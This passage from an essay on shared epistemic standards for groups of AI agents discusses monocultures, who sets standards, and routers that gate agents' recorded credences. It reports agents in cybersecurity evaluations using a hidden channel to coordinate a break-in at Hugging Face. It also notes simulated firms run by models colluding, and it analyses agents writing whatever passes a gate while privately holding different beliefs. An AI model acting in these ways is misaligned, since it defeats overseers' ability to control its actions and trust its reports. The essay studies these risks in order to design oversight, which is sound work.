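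Wynn and colleagues chose arbitrary rules so that models couldn't know them from training. A norm such as "check the register before you say a pump is approved" may be easier to infer because it has an obvious reason behind it. But it may be harder to learn by observation, because a report looks the same whether or not its author checked. A newcomer could learn to copy the phrase "confirmed in the register" without opening the register. It therefore seems safer to state epistemic norms explicitly, and to have a router name the rule whenever it refuses a claim.

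### Shared standards and shared errors

One objection to common standards is that they could make every agent wrong in the same way. Marchal and colleagues warn of "monocultures", in which agents with overlapping training data and similar goals frame problems and judge evidence alike.

The objection has force even when the common standard is better. Suppose ten water companies each use their own rule for accepting certificates, and each rule has an independent 10 per cent chance of letting a certain bad certificate through. On average, one company accepts it, and the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. If they all adopt a single rule with a 5 per cent chance of letting it through, they make half as many mistakes on average, but there is now a 5 per cent chance that all ten fail together. If the companies can lend each other safe pumps, the ten separate rules may be better.

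A partial answer is for groups to share a format but not their judgement. They could all record sources, private answers and reasons for changes in the same way, while each decides how much weight to give a register or a customer complaint. Loi's norms permit this because they prescribe procedures and allow different conclusions. A common format would also make it easier to compare the groups' rules and notice when one fails.

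The reply has limits. If a form has no space for hunches, none of the groups that use it will record them. Leaving groups free to make their own judgements doesn't guarantee variety either, particularly if they all use the same model or similar ones. In the simulated markets, firms run by different companies' models colluded about as much as firms run by the same model.

### Who writes the standard

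The other main objection is that whoever writes the standard gains power over what people come to believe. Even a neutral-sounding admission rule, such as accepting only official registers, shuts out customers who report that the water tastes of metal. On a larger scale, a few AI companies could decide which kinds of evidence count for millions of users. Marchal and colleagues note that standards of evidence and authority differ between cultures, and that search engines have already pushed less mainstream knowledge out of sight.

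Defenders can reply that this power exists anyway, and that a written standard at least gives people something definite to criticise. Models already treat sources differently, as Loi's ratings show, and nobody voted on how they should. Groups without official rules may also make their own. Asaria and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations found a hidden channel and used it to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within days the agents had mailboxes, signed messages and conventions for vetoing decisions.

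But people also need some way to change a standard they object to. Marchal and colleagues argue that a standard's legitimacy may depend on participation by experts, educators and the communities it affects. They propose giving communities a say in how AI systems use their knowledge, keeping a public record of significant model updates, and creating ways to correct errors. Loi's test is similarly based on whether the people who bear a rule's burdens could reasonably object to it. But the test doesn't settle who decides which objections are reasonable, and a company that applies it to its own rules will probably find few reasonable objections.

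Involving people in setting rules takes time, and a popular rule can still be inaccurate. It may help to separate how often a rule admits false claims and rejects true ones, which can be tested, from how to trade one error against the other, which depends on whose interests count. For example, the people who drink a water company's water should have a say in how many true complaints it may wrongly reject to keep out one false one. A company can settle that trade-off fairly easily for its own agents, but it is much harder for a provider whose default settings reach groups all over the world.

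### Private reasoning

A last objection is that enforcement applies only to what agents put on record. A router can hold an agent's official credence in a pump's approval at 0.26 while the agent keeps reasoning as if it were 0.59. The agent might also learn to write whatever passes the gate. Its explanations may not reveal this, since neither Loi nor Marchal and colleagues treat a model's stated reasons as a reliable account of how it reached its answer.

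For many purposes this doesn't matter. The company needs the right pump, and an agent's mistaken private view does no damage if the agent can't act on it. Letting agents disagree privately can even help, because an agent that still doubts the official answer may look for evidence that the others have stopped looking for. The operator should therefore apply the gate to actions as well as records, so that agents can place an order only if the official credence is high enough.

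That leaves the actions nobody thought to gate, such as what an agent searches for or leaves out of a summary. An operator could compare these choices with the official record, the way Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single credence predicts a model's other responses. If the recorded credence is 0.26 but the agent's choices fit 0.59 much better, the record doesn't describe what the agent believes, even in the thin sense of what it treats as true when it acts.
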